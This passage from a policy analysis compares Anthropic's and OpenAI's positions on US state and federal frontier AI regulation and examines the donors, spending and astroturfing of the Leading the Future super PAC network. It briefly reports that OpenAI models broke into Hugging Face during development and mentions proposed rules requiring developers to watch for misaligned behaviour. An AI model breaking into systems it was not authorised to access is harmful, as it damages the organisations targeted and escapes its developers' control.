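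The reasoning behind the charge is that a rich company can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than a small one, so strict rules protect it from new competitors, and that frightening the public helps get those rules passed. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, similarly argued that tougher regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

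Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million and had proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller developers of frontier models must still report critical safety incidents.

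Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. According to Kahn, Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tried to design proposals to slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that there would be long queues of models awaiting approval and that China would gain an advantage because it would not adopt the same rules.

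Sacks had little basis for blaming Anthropic for the state AI bills. By October 2025 the company had declined to support SB 1047 as first written, criticised the RAISE bill and endorsed SB 53. Legislators in dozens of states were proposing AI laws, many of them unrelated to the catastrophic risks that concern Anthropic.

Whether the warnings were fear-mongering depends on whether the dangers are real. By August 2026, the evidence on cyberattacks had moved strongly in Anthropic's favour. Mythos Preview had found software flaws, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had said its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks. The case on biological weapons still relied more on prediction. In June, Amodei had written only that such risks "may soon follow".

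### Who would bear the costs and who would gain

The companies that met the framework's thresholds would bear most of the direct costs. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and possibly Meta. A start-up that built its product on Claude or ChatGPT would have no new duties. A new AI laboratory would have none either, unless it both trained a very large model and reached $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A company of that size can afford an evaluator and will already have spent far more on computing power.

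Kahn defended regulation by comparing AI companies with restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to meet, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a fair answer to the idea that regulation always destroys competition, but it is less reassuring about an industry with only about five leading companies, where losing even one would matter.

The charge of regulatory capture is more persuasive when applied to the effect on Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic said that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. A company that already publishes its tests has little more to do when the law requires them, while a more secretive competitor has to catch up. That would benefit Anthropic, and it would also benefit the public if the tests are worth doing.

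Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a stronger complaint. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, told New York legislators that the original RAISE bill would burden them disproportionately. Anthropic's framework has a similar problem, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it after release, but an open-weight developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if the rules discouraged free alternatives, while start-ups that rely on those alternatives would be worse off. Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks.

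Anthropic may also benefit from warning about AI's dangers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that many critics of the industry think such warnings make the companies building AI look more powerful and valuable. The article called this criticism less compelling coming from Sacks and Musk, who had sought influence over AI policy by working for the president.

Some of Anthropic's positions are hard to explain as attempts to protect itself. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally seek immunity from lawsuits in return for following the rules. Anthropic opposed the Illinois liability shield, and its framework would not give companies immunity for complying.

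Anthropic was also proposing to give more power to a government with which it was on bad terms. When it published the framework, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. The same month, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model. Officials who could block model releases might well use that power against Anthropic first, which probably helps explain why the framework suggests barring them from favouring or punishing a developer for reasons unrelated to safety.

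## OpenAI's case for a national approach

OpenAI also says that governments should regulate advanced AI. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, a statement OpenAI dated 1 June 2026, lists "thoughtful regulation, rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" and broad access to AI's benefits among the things the company supports. By then it disagreed with Anthropic mostly about which level of government should write the rules and how much power a regulator should have. Reports that presented OpenAI simply as opposed to regulation matched its position in 2025 fairly well but were wrong by mid-2026.

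### The argument for one federal framework

OpenAI makes its fullest case for a national approach in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation. Khan (2026) noted in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

OpenAI's central argument is about expertise. Finding out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons specialists. The federal government has all of these, and OpenAI argued that no private company could replicate them. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that states should not have to make national security decisions for the whole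 country. This is the best part of OpenAI's case because it gives a reason for federal rules that does not depend on their convenience for AI companies.

OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models under voluntary agreements. Once CAISI had enough staff and money, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model could do and how well its safeguards worked. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block the release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

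CAISI would also have a deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A Congress that cut CAISI's budget could therefore make the mandatory test close to meaningless without repealing it. However, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that on the same visit Altman would press Congress to increase funding for the department's testing.

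The blueprint's other duties for large developers mostly follow the California, New York and Illinois laws, including Illinois's annual audit requirement. Assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically check models that companies used only internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

With that framework in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks. States would keep control of areas such as child protection, electricity and AI education. The commentator thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that this exchange could be "the Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good.

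OpenAI's second theme is access. *Intelligence as a Utility*, an OpenAI newsletter from May 2026, compared AI to electricity and argued that people should be able to use as much as they need. Lehane also linked access to security, writing in July that an inconsistent testing process would delay getting strong models to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Anthropic had acted on a similar idea when it gave Mythos Preview to cyber defenders first.

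OpenAI's argument about China is weaker. In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) wrote that state AI laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and so could help China catch up. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had just shown that the American lead was narrow. But Congress would find it about as hard as California to enforce a law against a company in China. The argument supports lighter or less duplicated regulation, but gives little reason to prefer federal rules to equally demanding state ones.

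By September 2026 Lehane was arguing almost the opposite, that strong safeguards would help the country stay ahead because people and governments would not adopt American AI unless they trusted it.

### From licensing to preemption

OpenAI once favoured stricter rules than these. In 2023 it advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A year later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government.

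The March 2025 submission to the White House asked for very little federal regulation. Lehane proposed a partnership that companies could join on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". Members would share what they learned about their models' risks and abilities. In return they would get help with government contracts, classified information about threats, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule, although Newsom had vetoed it six months earlier. Lehane cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year to justify the request.

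OpenAI was not unusual in wanting preemption, which was a common theme in the submissions that Just Security reviewed. But it wanted to override state laws without proposing a national framework to replace them, and even some people sympathetic to light regulation found this odd. Dean Ball of the libertarian Mercatus Center said "it confuses me a little bit" (The Verge Today, 2025).

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both, so its proposal would have added no California duties to those it had already accepted.

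The company also warned about the burden on small businesses: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It compared the possible result to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970s law that made housing much harder to build. The law Newsom signed met the concern about small businesses through its revenue threshold, but its clause on federal incident reporting was a much narrower version of what OpenAI had asked for.

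OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company came to support the law after it passed, so Lehane's later statement that it "has supported" SB 53 is misleading. By May 2026, OpenAI was describing the California and New York laws as the start of a consistent national framework.

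### The two Illinois bills

OpenAI's sharpest change came in Illinois, where by April 2026 it was publicly backing SB 3444, a bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced on 4 February. According to PPC Land, the bill would have protected frontier developers from civil liability when someone used their models to cause a catastrophe, which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage.

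Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported another bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reported that SB 3261 would have required developers to publish plans for safety and child protection, and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

OpenAI then dropped its support for SB 3444, after some of its employees had objected to its policy work. In mid-May it endorsed SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July. The company said in its newsletter that it backed SB 315 because the bill focused on the most capable models and the worst harms, and because it closely matched the laws in California and New York while adding independent audits. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* called SB 315 "a much stronger bill" than SB 3444.

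OpenAI changed its position on liability as well as the bill it supported. In March 2025 it had asked the White House for liability protection, and in April 2026 it still backed SB 3444's shield against the largest claims. In its June blueprint, it wrote that the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections, but the statement would be hard to reconcile with SB 3444.

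### How "reverse federalism" would work

Lehane calls OpenAI's current approach to the states "reverse federalism." Under this approach, several large states pass similar laws, which become a national standard in practice because the leading developers have to follow them. Congress then turns that standard into federal law. In his July account, California supplied the basic disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent checks. He thought other states should copy three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits.

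This allowed OpenAI to support state laws, within limits, while still preferring a national one. Lehane warned that if states added too much to the common elements, "policy creep" would produce the patchwork that OpenAI had complained about. He also thought that highly technical reviews of models should be left to federal experts.

The convergence he described weakens OpenAI's earlier complaint. OpenAI's figures of 781 state bills in March 2025 and about 1,000 that August covered all kinds of AI legislation, and most state bills never become law. By July 2026 there were three main state laws on the safety of frontier models, the subject OpenAI most wanted Congress to take over. They were similar enough that a developer could probably use much of the same work to comply with all three.

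Within weeks, on 21 August, OpenAI urged California to go further than other states by amending SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. By September Lehane was writing that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". Reverse federalism, which had begun as a way to keep state laws within agreed limits, now included raising those limits.

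### OpenAI's position by late 2026

On 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The rules would apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories but not to start-ups. Developers would have to watch for misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues a goal in ways that break human instructions or limits. They would also have to warn any organisation whose systems a model had broken into during development. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, even if the first law was imperfect.

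Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company also wanted Congress to require developers to pass an alignment evaluation before deploying a model. In his post, Lehane described such a requirement only as a step OpenAI had taken with its own Astra model. He did write that governments should set shared standards for when AI development should slow down or stop, which OpenAI had not proposed in June, but he did not explain who would enforce them.

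He also endorsed four California bills on the designation of independent safety assessors, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people who use chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic genes. The first is in tension with his July view that the federal government should handle technical reviews. He still preferred a federal system for choosing assessors but accepted a California one until Congress acted.

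On 15 September OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI had asked for such a mandate in general terms in its June blueprint, but was now supporting one in an actual bill. As introduced, the bill would also have created a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026).

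Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of separate bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. None of this had produced a law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

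Critics think OpenAI fought state rules until they became likely and then tried to shape them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that OpenAI's positions only seem contradictory, because its constant concern is "who holds the pen". OpenAI responds that the technology changed. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of the California bills, and wrote that it was now "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities".

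The timing of OpenAI's endorsements often supports its critics. OpenAI backed SB 53 only after failing to stop it. The legislature had already passed all four California bills when OpenAI announced its support for them, and Stanciuc reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before. A company gives up little by endorsing a bill at that stage, and the endorsement has little effect on the outcome.

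SB 315 is better evidence for OpenAI, which endorsed the bill almost two months before Pritzker signed it, while much of the technology industry opposed it. The request to toughen SB 53 also fits the critics' account poorly, because the company asked for duties that California had not imposed. But OpenAI had other reasons to ask, since its models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier and it was already paying for some of the safeguards it wanted the state to require.

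Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for newer ones, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had also made the point about costs when it opposed SB 53. SB 53's revenue threshold would limit the problem, unless California later extended the heavier duties to smaller developers.

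The jump in capabilities is a plausible reason for OpenAI's requests in August and September 2026, which came after the Hugging Face break-in and its warning about Astra. It is less convincing for SB 3444, because OpenAI abandoned that bill within weeks of supporting it. Employees' objections probably mattered more there. The complaint about wanting to write the rules is hard to limit to OpenAI, because Anthropic helped shape SB 53 and also asked for stronger rules as models improved. However, Anthropic endorsed that law before Newsom had decided whether to sign it.

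### Where the two companies stood

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed it | Did not support the first version; said the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Asked for it in March, alongside a voluntary federal partnership | Opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state laws in June |
| SB 53, California | Lobbied against it in 2025; asked the state to toughen it in August 2026 | Endorsed it in September 2025 |
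| RAISE Act, New York | Named it as a model for federal law in June 2026 | Criticised the original bill in June 2025; later listed the act among laws it had helped to pass |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Backed it by April, then dropped it | Opposed it |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Endorsed it in May | Supported it |
| Federal preemption, 2026 | Wanted it for frontier safety once a comprehensive federal law was in place | Would accept it for the same safety functions if the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals |
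| Testing before release | Mandatory evaluation by CAISI for the most capable models | Mandatory testing by developers, with review by an independent evaluator |
| Government power to block a model | Opposed in June 2026 | Proposed in June 2026, with limits |
| Export controls on AI chips | Wanted them strengthened | Wanted them strengthened |

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on most of what a basic safety law should contain. Both wanted large developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside checks, while sparing start-ups. Neither wanted to require government approval before every release. OpenAI's plan was stricter in one respect, because a federal agency would test the most capable models before they reached the public.

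Anthropic and OpenAI still disagreed about who should make the final decision when a test went badly. Anthropic would sometimes leave it to the government, while OpenAI would leave it to the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed on preemption, though less than before. OpenAI was more willing to accept an imperfect federal law as a first step, while Anthropic wanted a strong one before states gave up any authority. Lehane's September post did not mention preemption, but it still recommended the June blueprint, which called for it.

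By December, bills in Congress had departed from that blueprint. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. To support any of them in full, OpenAI would have to accept a federal power it had opposed in June and give up the single national standard it had wanted in return for regulation.

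## The case made by Leading the Future and its backers

Leading the Future, like OpenAI, prefers a single national standard, but it set out to get one by electing the people who would write it. Its launch announcement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), describes the founders as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators". They promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the politicians who supported them.

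The group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with the country's economic strength and national security. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted both statements when the group launched.

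These statements leave out some of the reasoning, which appears to be as follows. A company that sells an AI product online has customers in every state, so it has to comply with every state's law. Each new law adds legal work and may force the company to change the product, which delays American companies but not their Chinese competitors. Only Congress can replace the many sets of rules with one, so the industry needs a Congress willing to do it.

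Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale puts more weight on small companies. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, he wrote that AI could improve education and make the country much richer, but that "politically-connected lobbies" wanted to stop innovation to protect their own interests. He thought Congress should "take the lead" and side with the people building the technology. His complaint about lobbies resembles David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic.

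In January 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto also warned lawmakers not "to be distracted by demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind", according to NOTUS.

The group soon added protecting children and jobs to its message. In November 2025 it began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, claimed "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI", quoted in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* summarised the nonprofit's first advertisements as saying that lawmakers could protect children, jobs and intellectual property by setting standards that let American companies win. By May 2026 Vlasto was promising "a strong and smart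 national regulatory framework for AI" that would create jobs, beat China and keep children safe, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

Leamer was right that the public wanted the government to act. Quinnipiac's pollsters found large majorities for more regulation, but they did not ask whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

### How heavy a burden the state laws are

The launch announcement does not estimate what state laws cost companies or name any law that had slowed a company down. It does mention that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI infrastructure, and they were doing so while state legislators were writing their bills. State laws may still have imposed costs, but they had evidently not made the United States an unattractive place to build AI.

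The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois put their heaviest duties on large developers. Complying takes work, but Anthropic said that leading developers already did much of what California's law requires. The remaining paperwork seems very unlikely to make companies of that size lose their lead over China.

The laws also do little to support Lonsdale's concern for start-ups. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under California's SB 53, and a smaller developer of frontier models has only limited ones.

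State rules on particular uses of AI are a better example of the problem. A start-up that sells hiring software in ten states might have to check its product against ten different laws on automated hiring, and it has far fewer lawyers than OpenAI. But the federal frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026 would override state laws mainly on catastrophic risks and frontier safety, and would leave in place most of the rules that affect small companies. Leading the Future wanted something wider, which Vlasto described in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) as a "broad, national, consistent framework". A broad enough law could spare start-ups the cost of following many rules, but it would do so by cancelling more of the protections states had given their residents.

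A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued in August that fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that had acted were in effect creating a national standard. The three frontier laws support this. They differ on details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, but a developer can meet the strictest version everywhere.

However, the state laws are similar partly because the industry objected to the alternative, and New York's law was much stricter until Governor Hochul negotiated changes to it. In 2025 it was reasonable to expect large states to adopt conflicting rules for frontier models. By the summer of 2026 that had mostly not happened, which weakened the argument for urgent preemption.

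### Overriding state laws with nothing in their place

A federal AI law could set a floor, which would let states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would stop them. Leading the Future's argument depends on a ceiling, because states could keep adding different rules above a floor. Opponents mainly reply that a ceiling only makes sense if Congress has written some rules of its own, because otherwise preemption cancels the state laws and leaves companies with no specific duties.

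That reply clearly applied to the ten-year moratorium of 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported it. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. The launch announcement gave readers little reason to disagree, since it promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda" but proposed no rules for AI companies.

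The reply is weaker against the group's later position. Vlasto told CNBC in July 2026 that he wanted Congress to urgently settle on a regulatory structure, while the technology was still in its "early innings". His counterpart at Public First Action, Brad Carson, said that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Both groups therefore accepted that federal rules could replace state ones, but they disagreed about how strong the federal rules had to be and whether states should keep their powers until Congress had passed them.

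The Trump administration tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. Its executive order of December 2025 told federal agencies to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold funds from them. New York and Illinois both completed frontier AI laws after Trump signed the order, so Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) overstated its effect in saying that it had "neutered" the states. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, but Congress still had to act on what Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described as a sweeping set of recommendations for legislation.

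In July Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". He also pointed out that many Democrats had recently supported a bill on children's online safety that set a minimum federal privacy standard.

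Preemption was still only a proposal in early December 2026. None of the three most serious frontier AI bills in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws, so Congress had moved away from Leading the Future's founding goal on preemption.

### Who gave the money

The launch announcement listed five supporters: Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investor Ron Conway, Lonsdale, and Perplexity. Filings with the Federal Election Commission show that they were far from equal partners, though news reports often presented them as roughly equal.

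| Donor | Date | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16Z Capital Management, half attributed to Marc Andreessen and half to Ben Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity | 22 August 2025 | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | 12 September 2025 | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
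| Ron Conway | 21 October 2025 | $500,000 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | By 31 December 2025 | $250,000 | American Mission |
| Marc Andreessen | 11 February 2026 | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz | 11 February 2026 | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the 2025 gifts to the main super PAC. NOTUS reported the gifts from Conway and from Lonsdale's company. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's money, gives the dates of Conway's gift and of the second round of gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz.

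The gifts in the table total about $75.9 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave 66% of that, and the Brockmans gave 33%. Conway, Lonsdale's company and Perplexity together gave $850,000, or about 1%.

Perplexity is also the only company in the table that makes AI products and gave under its own name. As far as the filings show, the "coalition of leading AI companies" consisted of a venture capital firm, a married couple and a few much smaller donors. Other companies may have given to the network's nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

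The filing records the first Andreessen Horowitz gift as one payment from a company within the firm and assigns half to each founder. Some reports said the firm had given $25 million, while others described the same payment as $12.5 million from each founder.

Andreessen and Horowitz made their second gifts on 11 February 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its donation to Public First Action, so they can't have been responding to the announcement. Citation Needed's figures show no further large donation to the network's super PACs by early December. Nearly all of the super PACs' disclosed money therefore came in two rounds, one in August and September 2025 and one in February 2026.

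### What the $125 million included

Leading the Future often announced more money than its filings showed, partly because it counted pledges that had not yet been paid. At its launch it said supporters had "already committed" more than $100 million, but the super PAC had received $25.1 million by then. The Brockmans' money arrived in September, and by the end of the year the main super PAC had received $50.1 million in donations.

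The $125 million that the group claimed for its super PACs and nonprofits in 2025 probably included promised donations too. According to NOTUS, the group said the whole operation had $70 million left on 31 December. Bloomberg Government reported that the super PACs still held $49.6 million of the $50.8 million they had taken in. If donors had paid in the full $125 million, the nonprofits must have received about $74 million, kept about $20 million and spent the remaining $54 million in four and a half months. That is possible, but the only large campaign the group had announced in that period was supposed to cost $10 million.

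In its next announcement, in April 2026, the network said it had raised "more than $140 million to date", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main super PAC had taken in $25 million since January, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Adding that to the earlier total of $125 million gives $150 million, a figure the group would presumably have used if it could. Most likely, the earlier total already counted some of the February gifts as pledges.

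The filings therefore confirm a little over half of the $140 million. The rest went to nonprofits that do not publish their donors, or had not yet arrived. Outsiders cannot tell how much is in each category.

### Why Brockman gave

Brockman explained his political giving in an interview that WIRED published early in 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* (2026), a hostile summary of the interview, reports that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. Brockman said AI could be "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created" and that the most important thing was to make it benefit everyone.

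He was right about public opinion. Gizmodo cited a Pew poll from September 2025 in which 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI. But a super PAC is an odd way to address that concern, because it can help elect politicians who like AI but may make the public more suspicious of the industry if voters learn who funds it.

In 2025 the couple gave $25 million to Leading the Future and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Trump cannot run for president again, as Gizmodo pointed out, but he was the person best placed to help or hinder AI companies during his term. In December 2025 he signed the executive order against state AI laws. The order does not show that the gift influenced him, because his administration already opposed state regulation.

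Brockman considers himself apolitical. When WIRED asked about federal agents killing two people in Minnesota in January, he replied that "AI is a uniting technology" that could be bigger than the country's divisions. His reply is less convincing because half of the $50 million went to a group devoted to one of the most divisive politicians in the country. Leading the Future, by contrast, supports candidates from both parties.

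Brockman also described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission, while OpenAI says that he and his wife acted "in a personal capacity". Both statements can be true, because a person can spend his own money on something he believes will help his employer. But Brockman's description makes it harder to treat the donations as unconnected to the company.

### How the network divides the work

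Moffatt and Vlasto come from opposite parties. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a campaign firm that has worked for many Republican leaders in Congress. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. The network they run has a separate super PAC for each party's races.

Leading the Future mostly passes the money it raises to other groups. Its report for 2025 shows no independent expenditures. It spent about $539,000 on running costs, including lawyers, consultants and an $89,000 poll, and sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission. It sent each group another $5 million in February 2026, according to Transformer, and another $10 million in the second quarter. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that it had $31.5 million left at the end of June.

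Think Big spends in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones, so the same donors can present themselves to each party's voters through a different group. By early December, Citation Needed had counted $18.7 million in spending by Think Big and $16.3 million by American Mission. The network spent money to support candidates of both parties, but the only candidate it spent money to oppose was Alex Bores, a Democrat.

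The founders also planned to work in state politics and chose New York, California, Illinois and Ohio for their first operations. Early in 2026, Leading the Future sent $3 million to a state committee called American Mission Florida.

Late in the campaign the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favoured data centres. It began running advertisements in mid-October. Transformer records that it spent $2.51 million, all of it supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

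Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), campaigns on issues. According to the launch announcement, the network's nonprofit side would develop policy, score legislators on their records, organise supporters and run "rapid response campaigns to counter misinformation". Leading the Future reported giving Build American AI $500,000 in October 2025. That is a twentieth of the $10 million campaign announced the following month, so other donors must have paid for the rest, unless the campaign fell short of its advertised size.

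Citation Needed argues that passing money through several committees hides where it came from. This is only partly true of the super PACs. Few voters will check, but anyone who looks up Think Big can see that most of its money came from Leading the Future, and can then look up that group's donors. Public records don't identify the donors to Build American AI, which is a nonprofit.

Leading the Future and the White House agreed on most questions of AI policy, but the group was not the White House's political operation. In April 2026 Axios reported that another nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, had Sacks's backing and planned to choose candidates by how well they supported Trump's AI agenda. Leading the Future could not apply that test because it also funded Democrats.

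### Complaints about the network's methods

The Campaign Legal Center complained to federal election regulators in May 2026 about how the network's super PACs reported their spending. Federal law requires a super PAC to name the people and companies it pays. The centre alleged that these super PACs had avoided naming them by routing payments through newly created Delaware companies. Think Big used Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission used Summit Ridge Media Group.

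If a super PAC pays such a company and the company pays everyone else, the public filing shows only one unfamiliar name and a large sum. Readers can't see which consultants made the advertisements or whether the same people worked for the Democratic and Republican arms. The complaint concerns where the money went and does not accuse the super PACs of hiding donations from Andreessen, Horowitz or the Brockmans. It is only an allegation, and the commission has to investigate before it can find a violation.

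The evidence about the anonymous accounts is firmer. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several X accounts that concealed who ran them. In June 2026, Build American AI acknowledged that one of its vendors was responsible for the accounts, according to Transformer.

One of the accounts, JonathanDoomer, posed as a critic of AI. It posted pro-China views, along with memes that promoted violence as a way to stop AI. Politico later called it a "strawman" for the arguments that Leading the Future thought its opponents were making. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy.

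That reply does not answer the main objection. The account would have given anyone who saw it a false impression of what people worried about AI believe, whatever the project's share of the group's budget. The nonprofit was supposed to be countering misinformation, but its contractor was producing it, possibly without the nonprofit's knowledge.

Lorenz had earlier reported on a campaign linked to Leading the Future that paid social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. She wrote that the agency running the campaign said it answered directly to Vlasto. Political groups often pay influencers, and the message matched what Leading the Future said openly. The objection is that viewers might not have known a political group had paid for the videos.

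Even OpenAI was uncomfortable with such methods. On 1 June, days before Build American AI's admission, OpenAI wrote that groups working on AI policy should be "honest about whom they represent" and avoid astroturfing, or disguising a paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

### Support for two state laws

By mid-2026 the network was endorsing state laws of the kind it had wanted Congress to override. Build American AI backed Illinois's SB 315 after the legislature passed it and shortly after OpenAI endorsed it. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, even though it had spent millions of dollars opposing Bores, the act's sponsor.

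Vlasto cited the RAISE endorsement to deny that his group opposed state laws. According to CNBC, the group opposed the version of the bill Bores had originally wanted but supported the one Hochul signed, which had weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. These positions are consistent, because a group that dislikes differing state laws can accept a New York law that resembles California's while opposing a legislator who wanted New York to go further.

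The endorsements are still a retreat from what the group said in 2025. Moffatt and Vlasto presented state regulation as part of an effort to slow AI down, and seven months before the endorsements their network was campaigning for Congress to override it. The group also gave up little by endorsing the two laws, since neither needed its help to pass.

The change moved Leading the Future closer to OpenAI's position and away from that of its largest donors, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who had supplied two-thirds of its disclosed money. The group was now praising SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Transformer reported that the American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed both laws. The firm declined to comment.

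## What Anthropic's money could and could not pay for

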